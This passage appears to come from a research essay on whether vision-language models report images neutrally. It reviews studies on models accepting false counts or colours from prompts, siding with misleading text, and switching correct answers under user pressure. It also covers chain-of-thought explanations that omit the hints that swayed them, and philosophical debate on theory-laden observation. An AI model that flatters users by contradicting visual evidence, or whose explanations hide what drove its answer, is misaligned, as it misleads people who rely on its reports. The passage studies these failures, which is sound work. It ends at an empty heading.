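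The result shows only that the model's image tokens contained enough information for someone who already knew how to use it. The researchers supplied much of that knowledge by deciding that the closest average should win. The model has to work out from the question's wording that it should compare overall style, keep three pictures apart, and turn the comparison into an answer.

Another experiment by Liu and colleagues shows that changing how the text uses the image tokens can improve answers without new visual information. They found keys that were nearly the same for every picture and blocked the text's attention to them in the last ten layers of LLaVA-OneVision. This raised the model's score on a test of whether objects are present from 78.1 to 81.2, while blocking the same number of randomly chosen keys gave 78.6. Some of the model's errors evidently came from how it used the image tokens,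 although a gain of three points leaves most of its errors unexplained.

### Testing a particular omission

When a VLM gives the wrong colour or material for an object, its image tokens probably contained the right one, at least in LLaVA-1.6-7B, so the error is weak evidence that the network failed to register that property. An omission from a free description is even weaker evidence. All these studies used direct questions, whereas "Describe this" doesn't specify what to include, so the model may omit the knife for the same reason it omits the colour of the wall.

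A successful probe is equally weak evidence about what the model will say. For example, a probe's ability to find knives in a model's image tokens is not enough to certify the model as safe for inspecting kitchens.

The cheapest test of the missing knife is to ask whether there is one. A correct answer, on photographs with and without knives, would show that the model can report it. The wording of the question can itself change the answer, however, so one "yes" proves little. If the model still misses the knife, the next test depends on what is in doubt:

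| Doubt | Test |
|---|---|
| The probe may have memorised its labels | Train it on arbitrary labels as well, and compute its selectivity |
| The best layer may have scored well by luck | Choose the layer on some photographs and score it on others |
| The model may not use the knife's tokens when it answers correctly | Replace them with average vectors, and compare with the same number of tokens elsewhere |
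| The model may be unable to use them when it answers wrongly | Strengthen attention to them, or copy in the tokens of a knife that the model does report |
| The model may see the knife but not infer the danger | State in the prompt that a blade sticks out over the edge, and see whether it lists the hazard |

Replacing image tokens can't explain why an answer omits a knife, because removing the knife from the tokens won't change an answer that already leaves it out. The researcher has to add or strengthen a signal and see whether the knife appears in the answer, as Song and colleagues did when they steered a model towards an object. As a control, the researcher makes the same change on photographs without a knife. If the model starts reporting knives there too, the intervention has only made it more likely to say "knife".

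## How the wording of a request changes what models say they see

Suppose a model is shown a kitchen shelf that holds one knife. A request such as "List the hazards" may change only which things on the shelf the model mentions. But if the model is told "Describe the two knives" and describes two, the request has changed what it asserts is there.

Researchers test this by keeping the image fixed and varying the text. An early example is POPE, a 2023 benchmark of yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a bottle in the image?", which make no claim about the answer. More recent tests add a false claim to the text. If the image comes first, the claim can't change the image tokens, so any shift in the answer must come from how later tokens use them.

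### Requests that overstate a count

*Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested LLaVA-OneVision, Qwen2-VL and Janus-Pro, each with about 7 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers kept only the photographs in which it counted the objects correctly. They then asked the model to describe one to five more objects than a photograph showed, for example "Describe the 4 waterlilies in the image" when there were three.

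With two to four objects, the models usually gave the true number, but they repeated the false number in the request in roughly 20 to 40 percent of cases, mostly when it was one too high. With more than four objects, they repeated it in as many as 80 to 90 percent of cases, however large the error, for example describing 59 cats in a picture of nine.

The models' uncertainty explains at most part of the change. They were less certain of their counts above four, but the correlation between a model's counting probabilities and its agreement with the false number was only 0.46 for Janus-Pro, 0.37 for Qwen2-VL and 0.1 for LLaVA-OneVision.

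A person who is told to describe four waterlilies might also go along with the number. The paper counts such answers as errors because the request includes the words "in the image" and the models describe flowers that aren't there. Asking for the count again after the description would be a useful extra test. If the model went back to three, the false number would have affected the description without replacing the model's original count.

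To find where the false number takes effect, the researchers disabled attention heads, the separate attention operations that run side by side in a layer, by replacing their output with an average. For each model they chose the three or ten heads whose removal most often restored the true count:

| Model | Repeats the false number (%) | Same, random heads disabled | Same, chosen heads disabled | Gives the true count (%) | Same, chosen heads disabled |
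|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 42.6 | 37.8 | 1.4 | 45.7 | 77.8 |
| Qwen2-VL | 56.5 | 54.6 | 3.2 | 37.7 | 70.7 |
| Janus-Pro | 64.1 | 58.3 | 10.2 | 30.5 | 70.9 |

Disabling the chosen heads hardly changed how well Qwen2-VL and Janus-Pro counted when asked directly, and it raised LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy by 4.4 points. Disabling the same heads also made models less likely to accept a false colour in the request, as in "Describe the purple banana". The share of answers that accepted the wrong colour fell from 99.0 to 4.8 percent in LLaVA-OneVision, but only from 85.2 to 44.6 percent in Janus-Pro. The models evidently still had much of the visual information they needed, and these heads affected whether their answers followed it.

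These figures can't separate sensitivity from criterion, because every number in the misleading requests was false. Disabling the heads may have made the models less likely to accept any number from the request, without making them better at telling correct numbers from false ones. Testing this would require the same kind of request with the correct number, so that accepting a correct number counts as a hit and accepting a false one counts as a false alarm.

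### Text that contradicts the image

In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave ten VLMs questions about photographs, documents, mathematical figures and web pages. Each image came with a text that supported the right answer, supported a wrong one or was irrelevant, and with a warning that the text might contain errors.

Two tests of models that are now old measured the effect of misleading text. On questions about everyday photographs, it lowered accuracy from 79.5 to 28.7 percent for LLaVA-NeXT-7B and from 78.4 to 70.8 percent for GPT-4o, while Claude Sonnet's accuracy rose slightly, from 66.9 to 68.2 percent. In the other test, the models had to identify a website's brand from a screenshot and the page's code, into which a phishing site can insert a false name. A false name in the code lowered accuracy from 87.4 to 41.4 percent for the open model Molmo-7B-D but did not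 lower it for GPT-4o.

Deng and colleagues measured how often a model sides with the text:

$$\text{TPR}=\frac{p_{\text{txt}}}{p_{\text{txt}}+p_{\text{img}}}$$

Here $p_{\text{txt}}$ is the share of answers that match what the model says from the text alone, and $p_{\text{img}}$ the share that match what it says from the image alone. Only questions on which those two answers differ count. If following correct text is a hit and following misleading text is a false alarm, the ratios give a rough $d'$ and $c$ for three sizes of LLaVA-NeXT:

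| Parameters | Follows correct text (%) | Follows misleading text (%) | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 86.3 | 85.5 | 0.04 | −1.08 |
| 13 billion | about 86 | 74.4 | 0.4 | −0.9 |
| 34 billion | about 80 | 67.6 | 0.4 | −0.6 |

The two approximate values come from a gap of about 12 points that the paper reports for the larger models. The smallest model followed correct and misleading text almost equally often. The 13-billion-parameter model was somewhat better at telling them apart. The largest model was no better at this than the 13-billion one, but it followed text less often, so the last increase in size mainly changed the criterion, meaning how readily the model follows text.

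Even the small gain in $d'$ may be an overestimate. When correct text disagrees with a model's own reading of the image, that reading is usually wrong, so the image was probably hard to read. The model could then follow correct text more often because it was less certain of the image, without judging whether the text was right.

Instructions made little difference. Telling Qwen2-VL-7B to focus on the image instead of the text lowered its text preference only from 16.8 to 14.2 percent. Training on 1,000 examples, which included correct, misleading and irrelevant text, had a much larger effect. It raised LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy with misleading text from 28.7 to 71.3 percent, though its accuracy with correct text fell from 92.3 to 87.6 percent. The gap between preference for correct text and for misleading text widened to as much as 40 points, so training improved sensitivity to whether the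 text was correct. When the researchers left text-only examples out of the training, the model tended to reject text whether it was right or wrong, as one would expect from a change of criterion.

Deng and colleagues ask in their paper's title whether VLMs have "blind faith in text". Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, found that whether a VLM favors the text or the image depends on the model and the pictures. They paired images with false captions, such as a dog with "A photo of a cat", and asked four VLMs what was in the image or what the caption said. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision made far more errors when asked about the caption than about the image, because they tended to report the image instead. Qwen2.5-VL-7B reported the image correctly 91.7 percent of the time on one set of photographs, but only 34.5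 percent on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny, blurry pictures.

Linear probes could decode both the image's object and the caption's object from the models' activity after the early layers. Another probe could detect when the two disagreed, with accuracy approaching 100 percent in the last layers. The models' failures therefore weren't caused by one source overwriting the other.

Hua and colleagues then multiplied the output of single attention heads in Qwen2.5-VL-7B by ten, at the last token of the prompt only. They found a "router" head in layer 11 that favoured whichever source the question asked about, and "promotion" heads that favoured one source regardless of the question. Treat reporting the image's object as a hit when the question is about the image, and as a false alarm when it is about the caption. If every error consists of reporting the wrong source, as most did, the results on the first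 set of photographs work out as follows:

| Head strengthened | Correct about the image (%) | Correct about the caption (%) | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7 | 86.0 | 2.47 | −0.15 |
| Router (layer 11) | 95.2 | 92.3 | 3.09 | −0.12 |
| Image promotion (layer 19) | 96.3 | 55.0 | 1.91 | −0.83 |
| Caption promotion (layer 13) | 73.5 | 96.3 | 2.41 | 0.58 |

In this table, $d'$ measures how well the answer follows the source the question asked about, and a negative $c$ means a bias towards the image. The router head improved $d'$ and left the bias almost unchanged, while the promotion heads mainly changed the bias. A test with only questions about the image would have ranked the image head as the best improvement, although it ruined the model's answers about captions.

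Hua and colleagues found the heads using this same set of photographs, so the results may overstate the router's effect. On CIFAR-10, which they hadn't used to find the heads, strengthening the router raised $d'$ from 1.72 to 1.94 by the same calculation.

### Prior knowledge against pixels

A request can also ask about either the picture or what a model learned in training when the two conflict. In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) edited photographs of familiar things to make their colour or relative size wrong, for example by turning a strawberry blue. They asked three VLMs either "What color is this strawberry?", where the answer should be "blue", or "What color are most strawberries?", where it should be "red".

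With the edited pictures, the models correctly answered the question about the colour of "this" object 82 to 84 percent of the time. On the question about "most" objects, they were correct only 38 to 47 percent of the time, compared with 84 to 87 percent when the picture showed the usual colour. They commonly named the colour in the picture even though the question was about strawberries in general. The wording changed their answers too little, and the image influenced answers that should not have depended on it.

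Golovanevsky and colleagues decoded each layer's activity into words to see when the answer formed. In LLaVA-NeXT, the object's usual colour often led in the middle and late layers, and the pictured colour overtook it near the end. They describe a shift in the mid-to-late layers in all three models, but in Qwen2-VL and Janus-Pro, the answer that led at first usually stayed ahead. For questions about the colour of "most" objects of a kind, the leading answer changed at some layer in 58 percent of cases in LLaVA-NeXT, 25 percent in Qwen2-VL and 11 percent in Janus-Pro.

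They also built a steering vector from the difference between the "this" and "most" versions of the question, and added it at the last token. Adding the vector over four-layer windows between layers 16 and 21 changed 90 to 94 percent of colour answers from the usual colour to the pictured one. Steering in the opposite direction worked in only 46 to 57 percent of cases.

### A user's stated opinion

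A request may also present a false claim as the user's opinion. *PENDULUM* (2025), a benchmark for sycophancy about images, defines it as producing text that contradicts the visual evidence in order to agree with the user's beliefs.

Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026), in *Talked Out of the Truth*, tested five models that write out reasoning before they answer. The questions concerned clock faces, pathology images, mathematical figures and social stereotypes. For each question that a model had answered correctly, the user put forward a wrong answer in one of five ways. The table gives the share of final answers that switched to it, with the last two columns averaged over all five ways:

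| Model | Plain statement (%) | User sounds certain (%) | User claims authority (%) | Average, single message (%) | Average, after the model had answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 78.9 | 17.9 | 51.0 | 43.4 | 44.0 |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.6 | 60.4 | 14.4 | 52.3 | 40.1 | 51.2 |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 30.8 | 9.7 | 17.5 | 17.0 | 23.6 |
| Mistral-Small-4 | 66.8 | 53.3 | 65.4 | 59.6 | 54.5 |
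| Grok-4.2-Reasoning | 52.7 | 24.7 | 39.3 | 36.9 | 10.8 |

In a single message, a bare statement of the wrong answer influenced four of the five models most, and an emphatic one usually influenced them least. This may be because a model treats a plain statement as one of the facts in the question and a confident opinion as something to check. When the models had already given their own answers, Grok-4.2-Reasoning switched far less often, but Claude-Sonnet-4.6 switched more often.

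The highest rates came from the pathology images. When the user objected after the first answer, the judges found that Claude-Sonnet-4.6's reasoning had given way in 95.7 percent of cases. But these were yes-or-no questions, and before any pressure the model had answered only 94 of 150 correctly. If it knew the answers to a share $k$ of the questions and guessed the rest, then

$$k+\frac{1-k}{2}=\frac{94}{150},\qquad k\approx0.25$$

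On this estimate, the model knew about 38 of its 94 correct answers and guessed the other 56 or so. Abandoning a lucky guess is different from denying what the image shows. Guesses can't explain all of the 95.7 percent rate, but they could explain much of the difference between pathology and the other subjects. The clock results are even less reliable, because no model had read more than 17 of the 62 clocks correctly.

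Because the user was always wrong, these rates also don't show whether the models became worse at using the image or just more likely to agree. Disputing both correct and incorrect answers would help separate the two. *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models* (Rabby, Papon and colleagues, 2026) did this for moral judgements about images. When a user disputed a judgement without new evidence, the models that corrected more of their errors also introduced more new ones. This suggests a general tendency to change answers, which is closer to a shift in criterion than to worse use of the image, although the study tested judgements about a scene and not reports of what was in it.

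### Whether the false claim reaches the image tokens

The head and steering experiments by Hua and Golovanevsky changed activity only at the last token. They switched many answers while every image token stayed the same, so a model's answer about a picture can change without any change in its representation of the picture. When the image comes first in the prompt, an ordinary request can change the answer only in this way.

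The layers involved are consistent with a sequence in which a claim affects processing early, and later layers settle whether the claim or the picture determines the answer. In the counting study, seven of the ten most influential heads in LLaVA-OneVision and five of the ten in Qwen2-VL were in the language model's first layer. The two models have different vision encoders but share a language model, and five of the top ten heads were the same in both, including the top two. The tendency to repeat a false number therefore probably comes from the language model. The heads that Hua and colleagues found were in layers 11 to 19, and steering between picture and prior knowledge worked best from the middle layers on.

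Text-only language models show a similar order when a user states an opinion. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found that a few early attention heads carry the opinion, and earlier work had found that the preferred answer changes in later layers. When a user pushed back without naming an answer, the model used a different mechanism, so this order may not hold for every kind of pressure on a VLM.

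PaliGemma, whose attention mask lets image tokens draw on the prompt, may work differently. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) compared VLMs when they answered from the image and when they answered from prior knowledge. In Qwen-VL and LLaVA-NeXT, the attention heads that mattered put 19 to 24 percentage points more of their attention on the image when the models answered from it. In PaliGemma, similar heads attended to the image about equally in both cases, and their effect came from changes in the vectors they attended to. One would expect this if the request had already changed the image tokens. Swapping those tokens between the two requests would show how much the answer depends on them.

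In an ordinary VLM, text that precedes the image could also affect the answer by changing the image tokens. Deng and colleagues found that Phi-3.5 followed the text more often when it came before the image, whether the text was correct, misleading or irrelevant. They suspect a bias towards whatever comes first in the sequence. Altered image tokens could also explain the result, and the model's answers alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

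### Whether explanations name the influence

A reader could discount a model's report of two knives if the model explained that it said two because the user had mentioned two, but explanations often leave out such influences. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, found that models rarely mentioned subtle cues in the image that had biased them, but mentioned explicit cues in the text more often. Some models also reasoned correctly and then abruptly changed their answer, which could be a warning sign of bias.

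Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What They Say*, counted how often models followed a hint and how often they mentioned it. In one task, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had to name the colour of a polygon. The misleading hints were marks added to the image that left the polygon's colour unchanged, a written suggestion, or both. On 50 scenes that the model had answered correctly without a hint, the marks alone led it to the wrong answer 44 times, and in 40 of those cases its explanation mentioned no hint.

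Adding the written suggestion raised the number of wrong answers to 49, but the number explained without mentioning either the text or the marks fell to 6. Even so, an explanation can disclose one influence and omit another. Of the 49 explanations, 35 mentioned only the text and just 8 mentioned the marks, although the marks alone had been enough to mislead the model on most scenes.

Asking the model to give visual evidence and mention any hints did not reliably help. On 40 polygon scenes, this request removed all 6 silent errors, but the model still followed the hints on 39 of the scenes. On 65 photographs with recoloured objects, it raised the error rate from 83.1 to 95.4 percent.

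An explanation may also present the user's claim as something the model saw in the image. When Islam and colleagues' models gave in to the user on the clock faces, their reasoning most often went wrong in reading the image. This finding is tentative, because human annotators agreed less about where the reasoning first went wrong than about whether it had. The judges could detect the error because they compared the second explanation with the model's earlier reasoning about the same picture. Someone who saw only the second explanation would read a description of where the hands point and couldn't tell that it had changed.

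To test whether the altered reasoning caused the wrong answers, Islam and colleagues replaced it with the model's original reasoning and kept the user's claim in place. This restored 79.2 percent of the answers on mathematical figures and 31.4 percent on pathology images. They conclude that the answer follows the reasoning, but the original reasoning may have restored the answers only because it stated them. In a similar test on recoloured photographs by Rahimiakbar and colleagues, inserting the model's earlier reasoning made 30 of 50 answers correct, and inserting only its earlier answer made 38 correct. When they inserted the reasoning with the answer removed, only 1 was correct.

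### Resistance in newer models

Rahimiakbar and colleagues also ran small tests on recent commercial models. The table shows how often each model followed misleading marks and text together, on questions it had answered correctly without them. The number of silent cases is in brackets:

| Model | Polygon colours | Recoloured photographs | Comparing pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 49 of 50 (6) | 57 of 68 (49 or 50) | not tested |
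| Qwen3.5-9B | 24 of 48 (0) | 8 of 45 (2) | not tested |
| gpt-6-luna | 12 of 34 (6) | 0 of 48 | 19 of 22 (19) |
| claude-haiku-5-5 | 15 of 36 (2) | 2 of 49 (0) | 19 of 21 (4) |
| gemini-3.5-flash-lite | 20 of 42 (0) | not tested | not tested |

The two newer commercial models tested almost never followed the hints on recoloured photographs, but they followed them nearly every time when asked which of two pictures was closer to a third in style or appearance. This fits the counting study, in which false numbers influenced the model more when it was less certain of its own count. A model's resistance on easy questions is therefore weak evidence that it will resist on hard ones.

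The change from Qwen2.5-VL to Qwen3.5 is large, but the models differ in size as well as training, and each was tested on a different set of scenes, those it had answered correctly. The commercial models ran under different conditions, so the models can't be ranked. Deng and colleagues provide better evidence that training can increase resistance, because they compared the same model before and after fine-tuning.

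## Whether a report of an image can be neutral

A model that describes two knives because the user mentioned two has not given a neutral report. Defining a neutral report is harder, because people use "neutral" in three senses, and a report can be neutral in one sense but not in the others.

In the strictest sense, a report of an image is neutral if it is invariant, meaning that the request doesn't change it. "Describe this" and "List the hazards" would then produce the same text about an image of a kitchen shelf, apart from the random variation many models show between runs. A captioning program that takes no text input meets this standard, but a VLM that met it couldn't answer questions.

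A weaker kind of neutrality, which can be called consistency, allows the request to change what the report mentions but not what it asserts. The description could leave out the knife and the list of hazards could leave out the cups, as long as the model would give the same answer about either object under both requests. The reports would be inconsistent if the description called everything on the shelf "safely stored" and the list of hazards included the knife's overhanging blade.

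In the third sense, a report is purpose-free if no purpose shaped the features behind it. A trained network can't meet this standard, because its training objective shaped its weights. A network with random weights comes closer, but it can't produce a sensible report about a shelf.

People who rely on a model's description mostly need it to be consistent. They can accept a short description that leaves things out, but not one that reports the blade in a different position depending on why they asked. Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, because a model that reports a knife in every photograph is consistent but often wrong.

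### A test with paired requests

To test for consistency, ask about the same proposition under two goals and compare how often the model asserts it. One prompt could begin "I'm making an inventory of this kitchen" and the other "I'm checking this kitchen for hazards". Both would end with the question "Does a knife blade stick out over the edge of the shelf?" Let $a(x,g)$ be 1 if the model says yes about photograph $x$ under goal $g$, and 0 if it says no. Over $n$ photographs, the effect of the goal is

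$$\Delta=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[a(x_i,g_1)-a(x_i,g_2)\big]$$

The photographs should include shelves with and without an overhanging blade. Measuring accuracy is not enough, as the invented knife detector from the discussion of sensitivity shows. When it was looking for knives, its accuracy stayed at 80 percent, but it reported a knife in 110 of the 200 photographs instead of 80, so $\Delta$ is 0.15.

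An average of zero can also hide changes that cancel out, so the test should count the photographs on which the two answers differ. Some answers will differ by chance or because of small changes in wording. The researcher can measure this by running the same prompt twice and by comparing two phrasings of the same goal. The goals make a difference only if they produce more disagreement than these controls.

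The proposition must mean the same thing under both goals. "The blade extends past the edge" does, but "the knife is dangerous" may not, because a safety inspector can reasonably apply a stricter standard than someone taking inventory. A free description can't replace the direct question, because leaving the blade out of a description isn't the same as denying that it sticks out.

Most of the experiments on misleading requests added a false claim or a wrong opinion to the prompt. They show that text can change what a model asserts, but they don't measure how often a change of goal changes it when the prompt contains no false claim or wrong opinion.

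### Theory-laden observation

Philosophers of science had a similar argument about people. In *Patterns of Discovery* (1958), Norwood Russell Hanson considered the astronomers Tycho Brahe and Johannes Kepler looking at the sun. Tycho thought the sun circled the Earth, and Kepler thought the Earth circled the sun. Both were visually aware of the same object, but Hanson denied that the state of their retinas could settle whether they saw the same thing. He held that observation is theory-laden, meaning that what people see depends partly on what they already know or believe.

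Thomas Kuhn drew on psychology for a similar claim in *Revolutions as Changes of World View*, a chapter of his 1962 book on scientific revolutions. In one experiment, people glimpsed playing cards whose colour was wrong for their suit, and at first saw only ordinary cards. Once they had learned that such cards existed, they could identify them in any glimpse long enough to identify a card at all. Kuhn suspected that perception requires something like a paradigm, the shared framework within which scientists work.

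In *Observation Reconsidered*, Fodor (1984) accepted part of this argument. An image on the retina is compatible with many scenes, so the visual system needs background assumptions to choose among them. In that sense perception is a kind of inference. But a scientist's theories affect what she sees only if perception can use them, and Fodor argued that it mostly can't.

Fodor's main evidence was the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions. The illusion persists in people who know the lines are equal. He concluded that perception is encapsulated, meaning it draws inferences from a limited stock of information and has no access to the rest of what a person believes.

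Fodor also separated how things look from what people conclude. Someone who knows the illusion still sees unequal lines but believes they are equal, because belief can draw on everything the person knows. He claimed neutrality only for how things look, and thought this was enough to explain why scientists with rival theories can agree that an experiment has failed.

Churchland (1988), in *Perceptual Plasticity and Theoretical Neutrality*, replied that assumptions don't become neutral just because everyone shares them and nobody can change them. If evolution had built the same false theory into every human eye, people would agree about what they saw and all be wrong. He called this "a universal dogmatism". He counted an observation as neutral only if its truth doesn't depend on any general assumption about the world.

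He also doubted that perception is encapsulated, because people can make an ambiguous drawing switch between a duck and a rabbit at will, and people who wear lenses that turn the world upside down adapt within about a week. His third argument was that even if perception were encapsulated, reports of it would not be neutral. He imagined a community that believes heat is a fluid called caloric. When its members touch a simmering kettle, they immediately judge that it has a high caloric pressure. Their sensations could be the same as ours, but they have learned to report them in terms of a false theory.

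In *A Reply to Churchland's "Perceptual Plasticity and Theoretical Neutrality"* (1988), Fodor answered that he had never claimed that vision is free of all assumptions. The assumptions built into vision concern matters such as how solid objects project onto a flat retina, and hardly any scientific dispute depends on them. People make the duck-rabbit switch by looking at a different part of the drawing, much as they can raise their heart rate by touching their toes a hundred times. Adapting to the lenses probably uses the mechanism that recalibrates hand and eye as a child grows. The theory of caloric affects how people describe an experience, but that doesn't show that it affects the experience itself.

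Ishida and Tsugita, in *Two Dimensions of Perceptual Theory Ladenness*, divide the dispute into one about perceptual judgement and one about perceptual experience, which explains much of the disagreement. The caloric example is strong evidence that theories affect judgements, but Fodor could accept this and still defend the neutrality of experience. Fodor also asks only whether perception is independent of the theory in dispute, while Churchland asks whether it is independent of all theories. A vision encoder that receives no text could pass Fodor's test for run-time goals and still fail Churchland's, because training has built assumptions into its weights.

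Fodor's distinction between current beliefs and long training also resembles the one between run-time goals and training objectives. He thought there was good evidence that current beliefs don't change how things look, but he considered it "moot", until there was more evidence, whether long training does. In neural networks, researchers can vary both the run-time goal and the training objective and measure the results.

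### Perception, attention and judgement in people

Zenon Pylyshyn later argued that cognition, including beliefs and goals, can act at two points (1999, quoted in Newen and Vetter, 2017, *Why cognitive penetration of our perceptual experience is still the most plausible account*). It can direct attention to a place or property before early vision begins, and it can help to identify the result afterwards. He held that early vision, the stage in between, is impenetrable, meaning that beliefs and goals don't affect it directly.

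In 2016, Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl defended the stronger claim that thought may have no such effect on any part of visual perception. They argued that many reported effects have other explanations. In a 1965 experiment by Delk and Fillenbaum, for example, people described orange cut-outs of typically red things, such as apples, as redder than neutral shapes cut from the same material. Knowing the usual colour of these things may have changed how the cut-outs looked. But people could also have seen the same orange in both kinds of shape and judged one to be redder, or shifted their attention to something red nearby, which would have changed what the visual system took in.

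Newen and Vetter reply that illusions are unusual cases, so they can't show that knowledge never affects perception. They also point out that each area of the cortex is connected to about 66 percent of the others, and that many of these connections run from later visual areas back to earlier ones. And if the perceptual system is large enough to include every process that produces an experience, it is hard to say why none of those processes counts as thought. Still, a connection between two areas doesn't show what information it carries, so the anatomy makes it plausible that beliefs affect perception but doesn't establish it.

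Vetter, Badde and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating cognitive penetrability of perception across the senses*, reviewed the evidence on whether cognition affects vision, hearing, touch, balance, taste and smell. They concluded that it can affect many of these senses but not all, and that the effect varies between them. For instance, people who smell the same odour labelled once as "parmesan cheese" and once as "vomit" don't recognise it as the same.

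The conclusion depends on what counts as a cognitive influence. According to Vetter and colleagues, researchers usually exclude shifts of attention from one place to another but include attention to a feature or an object. Looking for a red bike is harder to classify because it involves both a goal and a change in where someone looks. Vetter and colleagues recommend measuring sensitivity and recording early brain activity, because a person's tendency to give a certain answer is less likely to affect these measures.

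Tan and Deng (2026), in *Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment*, analysed brain recordings directly relevant to run-time goals. In the original experiment, electrodes recorded scalp activity while 63 adults looked at 56 photographs of Berlin streets. The participants saw each street nine times, each time before a different rating, such as safety, beauty or stress. Tan and Deng measured how much the responses to each pair of streets differed, and tested whether this pattern of differences depended on the rating people were about to give.

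To separate the effect of the goal from noise, they compared two halves of the participants. Let $w_i$ be the similarity between the halves' patterns when both prepare for rating $i$, and $b_{ij}$ the similarity when one half prepares for rating $i$ and the other for rating $j$. They based their measure on the ratio

$$\frac{b_{ij}}{\sqrt{w_iw_j}}$$

This should be about 1 if the goal makes no difference, and lower if it changes the pattern. The overall value was 1.06, and it didn't fall below 1 in any time window.

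This is only weak evidence that goals do not affect visual processing. Tan and Deng note that their measure tends to give high values, so it could miss a small effect, and that scalp recordings pick up little from deep parts of the brain. The nine goals were also very similar, since two underlying dimensions accounted for 85 percent of the variation between streets in the ratings. Judging safety and judging beauty may require much the same kind of looking, whereas reading a street sign would require a different kind. If a goal shifted the response to every street in the same way, the differences between streets would stay the same, so the measure would miss the shift, as CKA would in a network.

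Other recordings do show an effect of the task. For example, neurons in monkeys' primary visual cortex responded more strongly to a target curve, a result that Salehi and colleagues used for comparison. Researchers who don't count attention as a cognitive influence can accept this result and still hold that beliefs don't affect vision.

### When a belief shapes its own evidence

In 2012, the philosopher Susanna Siegel asked what it means for knowledge if beliefs shape perception. Suppose someone believes that a stranger is hostile and therefore sees a neutral gesture as threatening. They then take the gesture as evidence of hostility, even though their belief helped produce the experience.

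Image reports raise the same problem even if the model has no experiences. If a user mentions two knives and the model describes two, the description looks like independent confirmation of the user's count. How much support an answer gives depends on how often the model would give it if the claim were true and how often if it were false. For a "yes" under goal $g$,

$$\frac{P(\text{knife}\mid\text{yes})}{P(\text{no knife}\mid\text{yes})}=\frac{P(\text{knife})}{P(\text{no knife})}\times\frac{H_g}{F_g}$$

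where $H_g$ is the hit rate and $F_g$ the false-alarm rate under that goal. A "yes" from the invented detector multiplies the odds of a knife by 0.70/0.10, or 7, with no particular goal, but by only 0.85/0.25, or 3.4, when it is looking for knives. If one photograph in five contains a knife, a "yes" raises the probability from 20 percent to about 64 percent in the first case and 46 percent in the second.

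A goal that makes a detector's "yes" weaker evidence can also make its "no" stronger evidence. A "no" from this detector multiplies the odds that no knife is present by 3 when it has no particular goal, and by 5 when it is looking for knives. So a report that depends on a goal can still be good evidence, as long as the reader knows how the goal affects the rates of both false alarms and misses.

A request can also contain information about the image. People probably ask for a list of hazards more often when a kitchen has some, so a model could reasonably treat the request as weak evidence of a hazard, and its answer might become more accurate. But a user who combines that answer with her own suspicion counts the suspicion twice. If the report is meant to check her suspicion, the model should base it on the photograph alone.

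### Which arguments apply to networks

Researchers have to test encapsulation in people indirectly, through illusions and brain recordings, but anyone with a network's code can check for it there. In the usual VLM, no path leads from the request to the vision encoder, so the encoder is encapsulated against run-time goals. In SteerViT, text enters every other block of the encoder, so the encoder isn't encapsulated against those goals. Newen and Vetter's argument from backward connections therefore applies only to designs that have such connections.

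A network's wiring is a better guide to whether a correction can reach its image tokens than its resistance to correction is. If a VLM keeps making the same visual error after a user corrects it, the correction may have had no path to the image tokens, or it may have had a path that training never taught the network to use. The Müller-Lyer illusion leaves a similar uncertainty about people, who have no code we can read to check for such a path.

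The distinction between how things look and what someone believes is harder to apply to neural networks. Vetter and colleagues define perception by what an experience is like for the person having it, and none of the experiments on VLMs requires a network to have experiences. The image tokens can stand in for how things look, and the network's answer can stand in for what it believes. The comparison is loose because the answer may not report what the image tokens contain.

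That gap is also why an encapsulated encoder doesn't guarantee a neutral report. The prompt can't affect the encoder's output, but it can affect how the language model uses that output. A VLM's answer can draw on everything in the prompt, including the user's purpose, much as a person's beliefs, in Fodor's account, can draw on everything she knows. Golovanevsky and colleagues used steering to change answers in this way without changing any image token.

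Pylyshyn's two points of influence both have counterparts in VLMs. A system can crop a photograph according to the request before the encoder processes it, and a language model can weigh the image against the prompt afterward. Someone testing for effects on perception might exclude the crop because it changes the input. A person relying on the report has no reason to exclude it, because if the crop leaves out the bleach, the answer probably will too.

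Churchland's point about shared assumptions applies especially strongly here. Fodor valued observation partly because people with opposing theories can agree on what they see. But two users who get the same answer from one model have not made independent observations, because both answers come from the same weights. If training left the encoder poor at representing overhanging blades, both users could get the same wrong answer whatever their goals.

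### Building a model and using it

A developer might say that a VLM is neutral because nobody wrote a theory of kitchens into it. Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2024) examine a similar claim about models in science in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*. They use "theory" to mean knowledge of a particular field, such as biology or physics. Some philosophers say that machine learning needs no such theory, and others say that it needs theory at every stage.

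Termine and colleagues argue that both positions treat building and using a model as one activity. Developers can often build and train a model without relying much on the theory of the field, especially when the network learns its own features from the data. Applying the model and interpreting its output still require background knowledge. Developers could therefore train a model using little biology, and a biologist could still rely on a great deal of it to decide what the model's predictions mean.

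Training a model on captions needs no theory of kitchen safety, but when someone uses it to list the hazards on a kitchen shelf, either the user or the model has to supply a standard of danger. Whether bleach next to cooking oil counts as a hazard may depend on whether the bottles look alike and whether children use the kitchen. Two users could accept the same description of the shelf and still disagree about which items are hazards.

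A model that relies little on theory still has features shaped by a purpose. Predicting captions is a purpose, even if the developers know nothing about the things in the photographs. Termine and colleagues discuss scientific theory, so their argument doesn't rule out that a training objective affects the features. It does show that we can't decide whether a model's report is neutral in use just by examining how developers built the model.

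### What users and developers can do

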